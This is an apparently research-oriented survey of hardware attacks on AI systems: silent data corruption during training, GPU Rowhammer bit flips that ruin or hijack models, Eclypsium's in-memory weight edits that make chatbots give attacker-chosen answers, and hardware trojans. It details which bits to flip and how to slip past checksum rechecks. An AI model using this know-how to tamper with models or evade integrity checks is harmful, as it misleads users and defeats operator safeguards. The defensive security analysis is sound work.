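The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and counted it as unchanged if the result was within 1% of normal. For the smaller model, the outcomes depended heavily on the number format:

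| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16-bit, wider range) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

An attacker who wanted to make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing would almost never succeed if the model were trained in FP8, because the run would either crash or finish normally. The model's owner chooses the number format.

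Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared from 5% upwards and varied widely between runs. With FP16 and a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but one run in twenty ended above 192. Faults early in training did more harm than later ones. Errors in the weight gradients had little effect, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Errors in the forward pass or in the gradients passed between layers had a larger effect.

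Some damage was hard to see. In some runs, the loss settled above its normal level without triggering an alarm. In others, the loss looked normal, but the finished model scored lower on tests of reading and pronoun use. The usual safeguard skips a step when the loss becomes infinite or NaN. It prevented many crashes, but it can't catch errors that remain finite. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

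### The same bit can enlarge or shrink a number

A trojan's designer could choose which bit to corrupt. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested the effect of this choice by flipping single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one Nvidia L40S GPU. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in BF16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits.

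In the 60-million-parameter model, only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Tung and colleagues found that accidental faults alter exponent bits least often. An attacker would target those bits, which is one way a trojan could be much worse than a typical fault.

Choosing the bit still doesn't settle the effect. In BF16, the exponent code 127 stands for 1, and each step up or down doubles or halves the number. The fifth bit from the right in this code is worth 16, so flipping it multiplies or divides the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, point out, the direction depends on whether the bit was 0 or 1 beforehand:

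- The number 0.5 has the code 126, or 01111110. The fifth bit is 1, so the flip shrinks the number to about 0.0000076.
- A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, has the code 107, or 01101011. The fifth bit is 0, so the flip raises the gradient to 0.0625.

The owner can also reverse the direction of the error with a software setting. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. The small gradient above then passes through the chip as 2⁻⁵, with the code 122, or 01111010. The fifth bit is now 1, so the same flip makes the gradient almost zero, which does much less harm than making it 65,536 times too large.

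Larger errors don't always cause proportionately more damage. Training software usually limits the overall size of the gradients, ‖g‖, by multiplying them all by τ/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ. An error that makes ‖g‖ infinite makes this factor zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch, even if thousands of other GPUs computed their shares correctly. A smaller error can push the weights in a bad direction, after which the loss may take many steps to recover. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open which of these outcomes is worse for a sensitive model.

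### Quiet damage and loud damage

The damage from an error also depends on where it enters the calculation. In the attention part of a language model, each token has a query and a key, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and a value, which carries the information passed on. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. Errors in values or in the feed-forward part caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the most lasting damage.

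An attacker who wanted to do lasting damage and set off few alarms would therefore corrupt queries and keys. But a trojan in a GPU would need to recognise which operation was running, so it would no longer be entirely generic. In the backward pass, it mattered much less which operation was corrupted.

The studies disagree on where a model is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found the backward pass far more sensitive than the forward pass, while Tyagi and colleagues found that forward errors could be among the most harmful. The results may differ because the two groups injected different errors into different models, but the disagreement means that an attacker can't derive a reliable method from this research.

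### One fault, several outcomes

The same hardware can be harmless in one training run and ruinous in the next. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained models of several sizes on 12 faulty servers. The layer width is the number of values that represent each token. On one server, the results were:

| Layers | Layer width | Result |
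|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,304 | No corruption |
| 24 | 4,096 | Almost normal training |
| 12 | 6,144 | NaN |

When the researchers skipped every step that produced NaN, the third model still failed.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also mattered. At a rate of 0.0005, the worst of the 12 servers finished with a loss only 0.17% above normal. At 0.005, five finished clearly worse, and training on one of these never recovered. But when the researchers started from a healthy model already past the unstable early phase, the higher rate did almost no harm, and the worst loss was 0.05% above normal.

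*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten training runs at ByteDance that started from the same saved model on the same cluster. The loss shot up in six of them, at different steps, while others showed nothing unusual. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. One number in the result should have been about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

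A trojan wouldn't have to be this erratic, since its designer could make it add the same error every time. But the designer still couldn't control the error's effects, because they depend on the learning rate, number format, model size and stage of training, all of which the owner chooses.

The attacker's one crude control over the size of the damage is how often the trojan acts. After 1,000 training steps, the 60-million-parameter model of Altenbernd and colleagues had a loss of 4.30, both without faults and with a fault in one step in a thousand. The loss was 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. An attacker who could rehearse on a similar training run might use such figures to choose a fault rate, but one who finished the circuit before the owner designed the model would have to guess the rate.

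Controlling the direction of the damage is harder than causing it. None of these researchers tried to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour, so their results don't prove that it is impossible. But the faults pushed models towards different weights with no consistent effect on their answers, and in the case of server 11 the model even improved. Hardware can ruin a training run without any information about the model, but most of the runs in *LLM-PRISM* ended normally, and a corruption rate high enough to make harm likely also makes the corruption easier to notice.

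### Finding the faulty chip

When training is visibly damaged, engineers look for the cause. They expect some damage, since hardware failed about every 2.78 hours when Meta trained models on 16,000 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). They often suspect their own code first, and Zheng and colleagues report that they may spend weeks looking for a software bug that doesn't exist. But they eventually remove a chip that keeps causing problems. Faulty GPU arithmetic was once the leading cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU training described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), but it fell to fourth place, with 7.4% of interruptions, after the operators began aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 13 incidents in the first half of their monitoring and five in the second, as engineers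 removed the faulty GPUs.

Factory-style tests are a weak defence. The GPU vendor's diagnostics found only two of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested, even though nobody had designed those faults to escape detection. Repeating the actual training computation is more effective. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and recomputed the step whenever one occurred. Without this check, repeated faults raised the final loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.26 to 3.34, and across the three model sizes they set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 of its 10,000 steps. The check returned the loss to normal and made training only about 1% longer. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the recomputation. A trojan triggered by particular data would be triggered again if the same chip repeated the step, so the second result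 would contain the same error.

Another method, used in a system built by Zheng and colleagues, is to split the cluster in two, give both halves the same data and look for the first place where their results differ. The system has found 40 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, some of which made an error in only 0.000001% of repeated runs. The method assumes that at least one copy of the calculation is correct. If every copy contains the same error, the results match, and operators have to fall back on machines they know to be good and on the vendor's diagnostics. A trojan in every chip could cause such identical errors if it responded to the data rather than to a counter or the temperature, which would differ between chips.

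Comparing chips of different designs would get around this if they ran kernels with a fixed order of operations, such as those of Cooper and colleagues. An operator could then compare the outputs of two generations bit by bit, which might expose a trojan present in only one.

A checksum can detect an error without a healthy chip for comparison. In the traffic-sign layer, the weights for "stop" were 1, 1 and 2, and those for "right of way" were 3, −1 and 0. Adding the two rows gives 4, 0 and 2. Multiplying these sums by the activations 2, 1 and 3 gives 8 + 0 + 6 = 14, which matches the total of the two scores, 9 + 5. If a circuit changed the "stop" score from 9 to 3, the scores would add up to 8 instead of 14, revealing the error even if every chip made it.

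With real models, rounding also causes small mismatches. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for this reason among others, whereas Lei and colleagues made them work by calculating the totals in 32-bit precision. With 16-bit totals, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for their system to detect it as reliably. When the system finds a mismatch, it repeats the calculation and reports corruption only if the two results differ. That is sensible for faults, which rarely produce the same error twice, but a trojan that repeated its error would pass the second check.

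## Altering model weights in GPU memory: from random bit flips to chosen edits

A checksum can reveal a wrong multiplication, but not a weight that changed in memory before the software calculated the checksum. Suppose the third stored weight of the traffic-sign layer changes from 2 to 0. The two rows of weights now add up to 4, 0 and 0. Multiplying these sums by the activations 2, 1 and 3 and adding the products gives 8. The scores are 3 for "stop" and 5 for "right of way", which also add up to 8, so the check passes even though the network misclassifies the sign.

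An attacker can make such a change without a trojan. Researchers have altered the memory of ordinary Nvidia GPUs, sometimes ruining a model and sometimes making it give answers they had chosen in advance. How much they could control depended on their access to the machine and their knowledge of what was in its memory.

### One flipped bit in a 16-bit weight

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row over and over very quickly, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, matters for security because the nearby rows may hold another program's data, which the attacker has no permission to change. Researchers had studied it in CPU memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

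The card was an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. After 30 hours of testing on each of four memory banks, the researchers had found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two ruined every network, while the other two had almost no effect. The table shows one flip of each kind.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Top exponent bit flipped | Mantissa bit flipped |
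|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception V3 | 69.92% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. One flipped bit made them about as useful as guessing.

The number format explains the difference. The 16-bit format in these tests works like BF16, but it has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and a weight of 1 has the exponent code 15. A weight of 0.5 has the code 14, or 01110. The leftmost of these five bits is worth 16, so flipping it changes the code to 30, or 11110, and the weight to 32,768. With an activation of 2, the weight now adds 65,536 to a sum instead of 1, which swamps the other terms, and the next layer receives a nonsensical value.

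The attacker doesn't need to know what the weight was. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and trained weights are usually much smaller than that. Flipping the bit to 1 therefore makes almost any weight about 65,000 times larger. A weight between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinity or an undefined value. The lower exponent bit that Xia and colleagues flipped was 0 in some numbers and 1 in others, so the flip could either enlarge or shrink a number. The mantissa flips in the table changed a weight by one sixteenth at most, for example from 0.5 to about 0.53.

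The attacker therefore relies on the number format rather than the model. None of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, so the researchers could not ruin 32-bit models this way, although they expect a longer search would find a suitable bit. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most half its range.

The accuracy figures are also the worst of 50 attempts for each network. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model to a different random place in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. Two attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by a fifth on average, and eight reduced it by more than 99%. All 50 took about half an hour.

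Random placement can ruin a model, but it can't select a particular wrong answer. If the traffic-sign layer used the same 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of each weight in turn would have these effects on the photograph that originally scored 9 and 5:

| Weight hit | New value | "Stop" | "Right of way" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1) | Infinity | Infinity | 5 | Stop |
| Second (1) | Infinity | Infinity | 5 | Stop |
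| Third (2) | 0 | 3 | 5 | Right of way |
| Fourth (3) | 0.00003 | 9 | About −1 | Stop |
| Fifth (−1) | −Infinity | 9 | −Infinity | Stop |
| Sixth (0) | 2 | 9 | 11 | Right of way |

(The last weight becomes 2 because the format reserves the lowest exponent code for zero and very small numbers.) Two of the six flips turn "stop" into "right of way". An attacker who knew the weights and could choose where the flip landed would pick one of those two. An attacker who didn't know the weights would do little better than a random hardware fault.

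The attacker needs no special privileges but must be able to run programs on the victim's GPU, which some cloud services allow by letting customers take turns on one card. In the experiments, the victim's software also used a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately, and the card's error correction was off. Nvidia offers settings that give each customer a separate part of the memory or a whole GPU, and either would prevent this form of the attack.

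### Why page tables are easier targets than weights

Bit flips give an attacker much more control when they hit data whose meaning the attacker already knows. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the page tables on the same type of card instead of a model's weights.

A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in memory using page tables that are also stored in memory. Each entry gives the location of one page, a block of at least 4 kilobytes. In Nvidia's format, 46 bits of the entry hold the page's number. Eight other bits hold settings, such as whether a program may write to the page and whether the page is on the graphics card or in the computer's main memory.

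These entries keep programs apart because a program can reach only the pages listed in its own page table. If one bit of a page number changes, the entry leads to a different page, which may belong to another user. The researchers corrupted an entry in their own program's page table and could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

They used this access to copy secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and weights from a language model. They also changed one branch, an instruction that decides which code runs next, in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. That reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0% without altering any weights, so a check of the weights would have found nothing. They also took full control of the host computer with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.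 Two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained control of the host but worked only with the IOMMU off.

The semantic gap is narrow for a page table because the GPU has to interpret the table to translate addresses. Engineers fix the positions of the page number and the bit that forbids writing when they design the chip. These positions are the same whether the GPU is running a language model or a weather simulation, and retraining, quantization and larger batches don't change them. The chip's design doesn't record what a weight means, because no circuit needs that information.

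An attacker who knows the format of the page tables still has to find them in memory. Nvidia's driver decides where they go, and Nvidia has published little about how it chooses. Lin and colleagues had to modify the driver on their own machine to find the tables. The format should stay the same for the life of the chip, but a new driver version could put the tables somewhere else.

The matrix library falls between page tables and weights in this respect. The chip's design determines what each instruction does, but Nvidia's programmers decide which instruction controls an important choice, and they can move that choice to a different instruction in the next release. Until then, the same alteration affects every model that uses that part of the library.

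| What the attacker changes | Who or what gives it its meaning | How long the knowledge lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Page-table entry | The GPU's translation circuits | As long as the chip |
| Library instruction | The library's programmers | Until that code changes |
| Weight | Training | Until the owner retrains or replaces the model |

A hardware trojan could also provide this kind of access. A chip designer knows the page-table format years before anyone trains the models that the chip will run, and researchers have altered processors to give chosen software such access. An attacker who has it can change any number in memory, but still has to find out which numbers make a model behave in a particular way.

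### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

Nvidia responded to the first attack by publishing a list of affected GPUs and advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. ECC stores a few extra bits with each small group of data. The GPU can then repair one wrong bit in the group and detect two, but three can cause it to make a false repair. *GPUHammer* found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. ECC also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Partly for these reasons, some owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

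ECC was a good defence as long as attackers could produce only a few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more on four workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory:

| GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 |

The abstract describes this as up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks achieved, but that figure compares an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the number rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in the first attack to 114,488, about 7,200 times as many. That is about 150 times as many as GDDRHammer, the best earlier attack on the A6000, produced.

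ECC would have repaired nearly all of these errors. The researchers found roughly 189,000 flips in the 16 memory banks they tested across the four cards, but only 387 groups of data had two wrong bits, and only two groups had three. The group counts assume that ECC works on groups of 16 bytes, as earlier analysis of these cards suggests. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double errors and both triple errors.

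The remaining errors were still enough for an attack. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, so an attacker could repeatedly interrupt other users' work. Lin and colleagues also gained unauthorized access through the page tables with ECC on, because the rare triple errors can pass as corrected data and the GPU doesn't stop immediately when it detects a double error. They tested this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't let them turn ECC on.

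All of these successful attacks were on GDDR6 memory in Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, but a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 showed no flips in the 2025 tests. Neither did an A100, a datacenter GPU that uses HBM2e memory instead. *GPUHammer* suggests several possible reasons for the A100's result, including a stronger built-in defence and error correction inside the memory chips that hides single flips. The H100 and the consumer RTX 5090 also have this kind of error correction.

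The A100's result doesn't show that such memory is immune. The attack on the A100 used only patterns weaker than those in *GPUThor*, and other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2, an older version of the same memory, using special test equipment. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's security notice suggests that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell generations may be affected, a broader range than the published attacks cover.

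The researchers reported each attack to Nvidia before publishing it. In response to the *GPUBreach* report, Nvidia said it might update its notice. It received the *GPUThor* findings on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep them secret until 25 August, when it planned to release a new notice.

### Edits chosen in advance

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which altered models gave the answers an attacker wanted. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two cases. In one, Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights to raise its estimated probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate help. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and the user sees no sign that anything has changed.

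This attack requires control of something that already has permission to change the GPU's memory, but not malicious circuitry or Rowhammer. The press report *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) said that hackers could target the hardware underlying major AI models, which is true in a broad sense.

An operator usually checks a model's file before loading it. Once the weights are in memory, "a sufficiently privileged component can alter that state", according to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The earlier check will not reveal the change. The same applies to the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before each conversation.

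*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists several parts of a server that have such privileges: software, firmware (the built-in programs that run a machine's components), memory controllers, management processors and connected devices. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker has to break into the server or compromise one of these components first. The Rowhammer attacks start with much less access, since they need only an ordinary account that can run programs on the GPU.

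To change a chosen answer, the attacker also has to find out which model is loaded, where its weights are and what number format they use, and then work out which weights to change and by how much. The last step requires a copy of the model to experiment on. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who controls the host can usually copy the one running there. The "less than a minute" presumably doesn't include this preparation.

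In the traffic-sign layer, an attacker with this knowledge could set the sixth weight to 2 and turn "stop" into "right of way". A lucky bit flip would have produced the same number, but this attacker doesn't depend on luck or on which memory bits are weak. The edit would also raise the "right of way" score for any other photograph where the third activation is positive, so the attacker would have to test it on many photographs to see what else it changed.

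For the same reason, it's hard to judge how precise Eclypsium's edits were. Eclypsium doesn't report how far the Taiwan estimate rose, or whether the altered models' answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. A model that had become more pessimistic about every conflict would also give a higher estimate for Taiwan. The chest-pain case is more striking, but one bad answer is little evidence of how the model would respond to a differently worded question.

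There are still reasons to take the demonstration seriously. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Nvidia took part, according to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). Eclypsium sells products that protect this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger. It states that the problem is not specific to Nvidia's hardware. This follows from the method, because any accelerator that loads its weights from a host has to let the host write them.

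Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protection can effectively block this route. This protection should stop an attack from a compromised network card or storage device, because a server can restrict which parts of memory those devices may reach. It will do less against an attacker who controls the operating system or the driver, which normally set the restrictions. The IOMMU, which provides this kind of protection, didn't prevent the host from being compromised in the *GPUBreach* experiments.

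Confidential computing is more relevant to an attack from the host. It isolates a customer's programs and data in a protected virtual machine that even the server's operator isn't supposed to read or change. But it wouldn't protect against malicious software inside that virtual machine, including the program that loads the model.

### The host knows where every weight is

A trojan's designer would have to guess a matrix's storage order, precision, sharding and starting address years in advance, but the software that loads the model needs these details to work. This software usually reads each matrix's name, shape and number format from a file, copies the matrix to the GPU and keeps track of its address. An attacker who controls the software can look up where a weight is stored.

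Updating the model doesn't protect the weight from this attacker either. If the operator shards the model differently or converts it to 8 bits, the software gets the new addresses and format when it loads the new version. After retraining, the attacker may have to recalculate the edit, but can do so using a copy of the retrained model. Programmability therefore doesn't prevent targeted tampering by software that has access to the memory layout.

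An attacker may also be able to combine the two kinds of attack. Eclypsium assumes that the attacker already has privileged access, while *GPUBreach* gained full control of a host from an ordinary user's program. On a server with a vulnerable card, a customer with no special rights might therefore gain the access needed for chosen edits. The researchers demonstrated these steps separately and on different systems, and the large datacenter GPUs with HBM have so far not been vulnerable to the first.

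An edit in memory has weaknesses that a trojan doesn't. It disappears when the operator reloads the model, and it affects only the servers the attacker has reached. An operator could also find it by regularly comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy, if the comparison doesn't rely on the compromised software. An attacker with full control of a host also has simpler options, such as changing the chatbot's instructions or replacing its answers before they reach the user. Altering the weights is mainly useful for avoiding checks on the model's file, its instructions and its network traffic.

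This attack is hardest to carry out on the designs that are most exposed to a trojan at the factory. If a FINN accelerator has its weights built in as constants, the host cannot change them while the accelerator is running. The host cannot change the weights of a Taalas chip either, apart from its small sets of add-on weights. A GPU is more vulnerable because it has to accept new weights from its host to be useful at all.

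## Trojaned processors that leave the targeting to software

Eclypsium demonstrated that software controlling a GPU's host can find a chosen weight and change it. A hardware trojan could help an attacker gain that control by giving a program more privileges than the owner intended. The program would then find and change the weight. Because the circuit itself doesn't have to recognise weights, a designer can finish it years before anyone trains the model. This is the main argument against relying on the semantic gap for protection.

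### Hardware that supports attacks

King, Tucek and colleagues made this argument about ordinary processors in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008). They criticised an earlier trojan, designed at IBM, that took 406 gates in simulation and could only leak the secret keys of one type of encryption. They also pointed out that the information an attacker wants rarely corresponds directly to anything in the circuitry. A circuit can easily make a chip fail after two years, but it's hard to see how one could pick out a company's database and delete it. They instead put a general capability in the hardware and wrote each attack as software.

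Researchers built two versions of such a trojan into the Leon3, an open-source processor. In one, the processor stops enforcing memory permissions for a program that supplies a secret code. The researchers' program then gained root access, which gives control of the whole machine, without a password or an entry in the logs.

The other version, called shadow mode, runs hidden code with full privileges in a reserved part of the processor's cache, where other software can't see it. The researchers used it for one attack that let anyone who knew a secret password log in to any account, and another that stole users' passwords and sent them over the network.

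Both changes were small compared with the original processor's roughly 1.79 million gates. The memory change added 959 gates (0.05%) and 68 lines of source code, while shadow mode added 1,341 gates (0.08%) and 117 lines. The researchers loaded the altered processors onto an FPGA running Linux and ran the root and login attacks on it. They tested the password theft only in a simulator.

The password theft is the closest of the three to an attack on a model, because a password in memory looks like any other data. The hidden code, not the circuit, located the password. Program files list by name the library functions they use, and the code used those names to find where programs read what a user types. That convention is part of the operating system, and the processor's designer didn't need to know about it. If the software changed, the attacker could send new code over the network and keep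 using the same circuit.

### A2: one privilege bit in a manufactured chip

King and colleagues changed the processor's source code. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker at the factory, who receives only the finished layout and has to fit the trojan into its empty spaces. The target was the OR1200, another open-source processor. Like most processors, it has a privilege bit that records whether it is running an ordinary program or the operating system. The trojan lets the attacker's program switch that bit and so take full control of the processor.

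The trigger is about the size of one or two standard cells that each store a single bit, and the whole trojan occupies less than 0.08% of the chip. The smallest earlier design with the same effect used 25 gates. Ordinary digital simulation misses the trigger because it relies on continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Yang and colleagues therefore had the processor manufactured, using a 65-nanometre process.

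The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. The chip had only 128 kilobytes of main memory, far too little for Linux, so the experiment ended when the program gained its privileges, without taking over an operating system. King and colleagues had taken over an operating system, but not on a manufactured chip, so the two results support each other but neither covers the whole attack.

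Yang and colleagues also describe a "semantic gap" between the names in a chip's source code and the unlabelled wires in its layout. They knew which wire was which because they had designed the chip, but they also identified the privilege bit in a version of the circuit without meaningful names. An attacker can close this gap before the chip exists, because the processor's published specification defines what the privilege bit does.

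They expected a similar trojan to be easier to build into the much larger x86 processors from Intel and AMD, and harder to find there, but they didn't test one. They did foresee that, because an x86 processor has several copies of the same arithmetic units, a trojan that monitored one copy might miss the attacker's program when it ran on another. This difficulty could be greater on a GPU, which has far more copies.

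### Trojans that software switches on

A2 is connected to the rest of the chip during factory testing, even though it does nothing. *Soft-HaT* (Alam, Nahiyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a trojan that stays disconnected until a program permanently alters an electronic fuse. Until then, the trojan has no power and no effect that a test could detect. Afterwards, it remains after a restart, and no software update can remove it.

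Alam and colleagues demonstrated two payloads on an open-source system running in an FPGA. One leaked data from memory that only authorised users could read, and the other permanently disabled the system. They call the trojan "truly untestable", but accept that a defender could find it by imaging the chip and comparing the image with a trusted layout. Such a layout is hard to obtain for a commercial chip. They list GPUs among the chips that an attacker could alter and datacenters among the places where the attack could happen, but they demonstrated the attack on a small general-purpose processor.

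This design makes the trojan harder to find before the chip goes into service. The attacker still has to know just as much about a model, because both payloads are generic and software would have to supply the targeting.

Researchers have also tried to catch such trojans during operation. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) aims to detect analog trojans from within the chip. Alam and colleagues describe a technique from Hou's group that monitors a set of sensitive signals and alerts the processor when one switches unusually often. They argue that this technique would have trouble detecting a trojan that needs only a single change to the hardware.

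### Hidden instructions in an AI accelerator

All of these trojans are in general-purpose processors, but A. Bhuekar's *A cross-layer threat model for automated AI accelerator design platforms* (2025) applies a similar idea to Gemmini, an open-source tool that generates accelerators for matrix multiplication. Gemmini's accelerators take their instructions from a separate processor, so they are closer to a TPU than to a FINN pipeline. Ahmed and colleagues, whose own trojan relies on a compromised FINN compiler, credit Bhuekar with demonstrating attacks in which hidden instructions trigger changes to individual bits of a model's parameters.

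Their one-sentence summary doesn't mention a manufactured chip, a success rate or the size of the added circuitry, so it is weak evidence about how well the attack works. It also leaves unclear who chooses the bits. If the designer fixes their addresses in the circuit, the attack has the same timing problem as any other targeted trojan. If the program that issues the instruction supplies the addresses, the designer can finish the circuit before the model exists.

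The traffic-sign layer illustrates the second arrangement. Suppose its weights are in the 16-bit format used earlier, and a hidden instruction flips the top exponent bit of whichever weight a program selects. If the program selects the third weight, that weight changes from 2 to 0 and the network's output changes from "stop" to "right of way". If it selects the second weight, the network still outputs "stop". The circuit does the same thing in both cases, so the attack's success depends on the information about the model built into the program.

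### The price of relying on software

Leaving the targeting to software doesn't save much space on the chip. The 25-gate trojan that Yang and colleagues used for comparison occupied about 80 square micrometres. The circuits in HAMLOCK, a far more targeted attack, are similar in size, although HAMLOCK assumed a somewhat finer process. But the attacker no longer has to predict which neurons to monitor, as HAMLOCK's designer did. The designer of a privilege trojan only has to know how the processor protects its memory.

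A trojan that leaves the targeting to software requires the attacker to get a program onto the machine. A HAMLOCK trojan, by contrast, can sit in a camera with no network connection and activate when somebody holds up the right picture. The DPU trojan of Warnecke and colleagues needs outside help once, to load the replacement weights, and then works alone. King and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of needing a program for their memory-access design. The program can start with the lowest privileges, but it has to be running on the machine, where other software can see it, at least until it uses its new access to hide itself.

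Defenders can also look for the program that such a trojan relies on. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) proposes a checker that sits between a processor and its main memory and monitors the instructions the processor fetches, to detect when a trojan makes it run malicious code. This checker would probably miss shadow mode, because shadow mode's instructions come from the reserved part of the cache and never cross the connection to main memory.

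Shadow mode has a different weakness because it takes cache away from other programs. When King and colleagues kept it running throughout their benchmarks, the machine slowed by 13.0% on average. When they used it only long enough to log in and copy a password file, the slowdown was 1.34%, almost the same as the 1.32% they measured when they logged in with the real password and copied the same file. The processor's caches held only 4 and 8 kilobytes, so a modern chip would lose a much smaller share of its cache to the same amount of hidden code. But an attacker who wanted to alter a model's answers for months would need to keep such code active or make a change that lasted without it.

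The attacker may also have to compromise two parts of the supply chain. *CRESS* (2026) presents a scheme for rating attacks on hardware and applies it to a RISC-V microcontroller that Hepp and Sigl had manufactured with four trojans in it. One of these leaks data through the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. It requires changes to both the chip's RTL and the compiler for its software, so *CRESS* rates the necessary intrusion into the supply chain as high. The same vendor often supplies an accelerator and its compiler, drivers and libraries, which would make changing both hardware and software easier for a malicious vendor but not necessarily for one rogue chip designer.

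If a defender finds the program, the attacker loses it but keeps the circuit. Engineers can delete the program and reinstall the machine, but they won't find a software bug that let the program gain its privileges, because there isn't one. Finding the circuit is much more expensive. King and colleagues cite a figure from 2000 of up to a week and $250,000 to reverse-engineer one chip, which destroys it. Chips have become far more complicated since. Until somebody identifies the hardware as the cause, the attacker can return with different software, written for whichever model the machine is then running.

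An attacker who can already run the software that such a trojan needs on a server may not need the trojan, because they may find an ordinary software vulnerability that gives the same privileges at far lower cost and without years of waiting. A trojan is more attractive if the attacker wants access that survives every software update, or expects the target's software to be well defended. King and colleagues thought that governments and organised criminals might find it worth the cost, but not casual hackers.

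### What would be different on a GPU

None of these experiments put a trojan in a GPU. Several steps of such an attack have some evidence behind them, but from different machines:

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit gives an ordinary program full control of a CPU | King and colleagues on an FPGA running Linux, Yang and colleagues on manufactured chips | A test on a modern server processor |
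| A small circuit gives a program control of a GPU's memory | *GPUBreach*, which gained this control with Rowhammer | A test with a trojan |
| A program with that control changes a model's answer as planned | Eclypsium's demonstration, which began with privileged access | Figures on how precise the change was |

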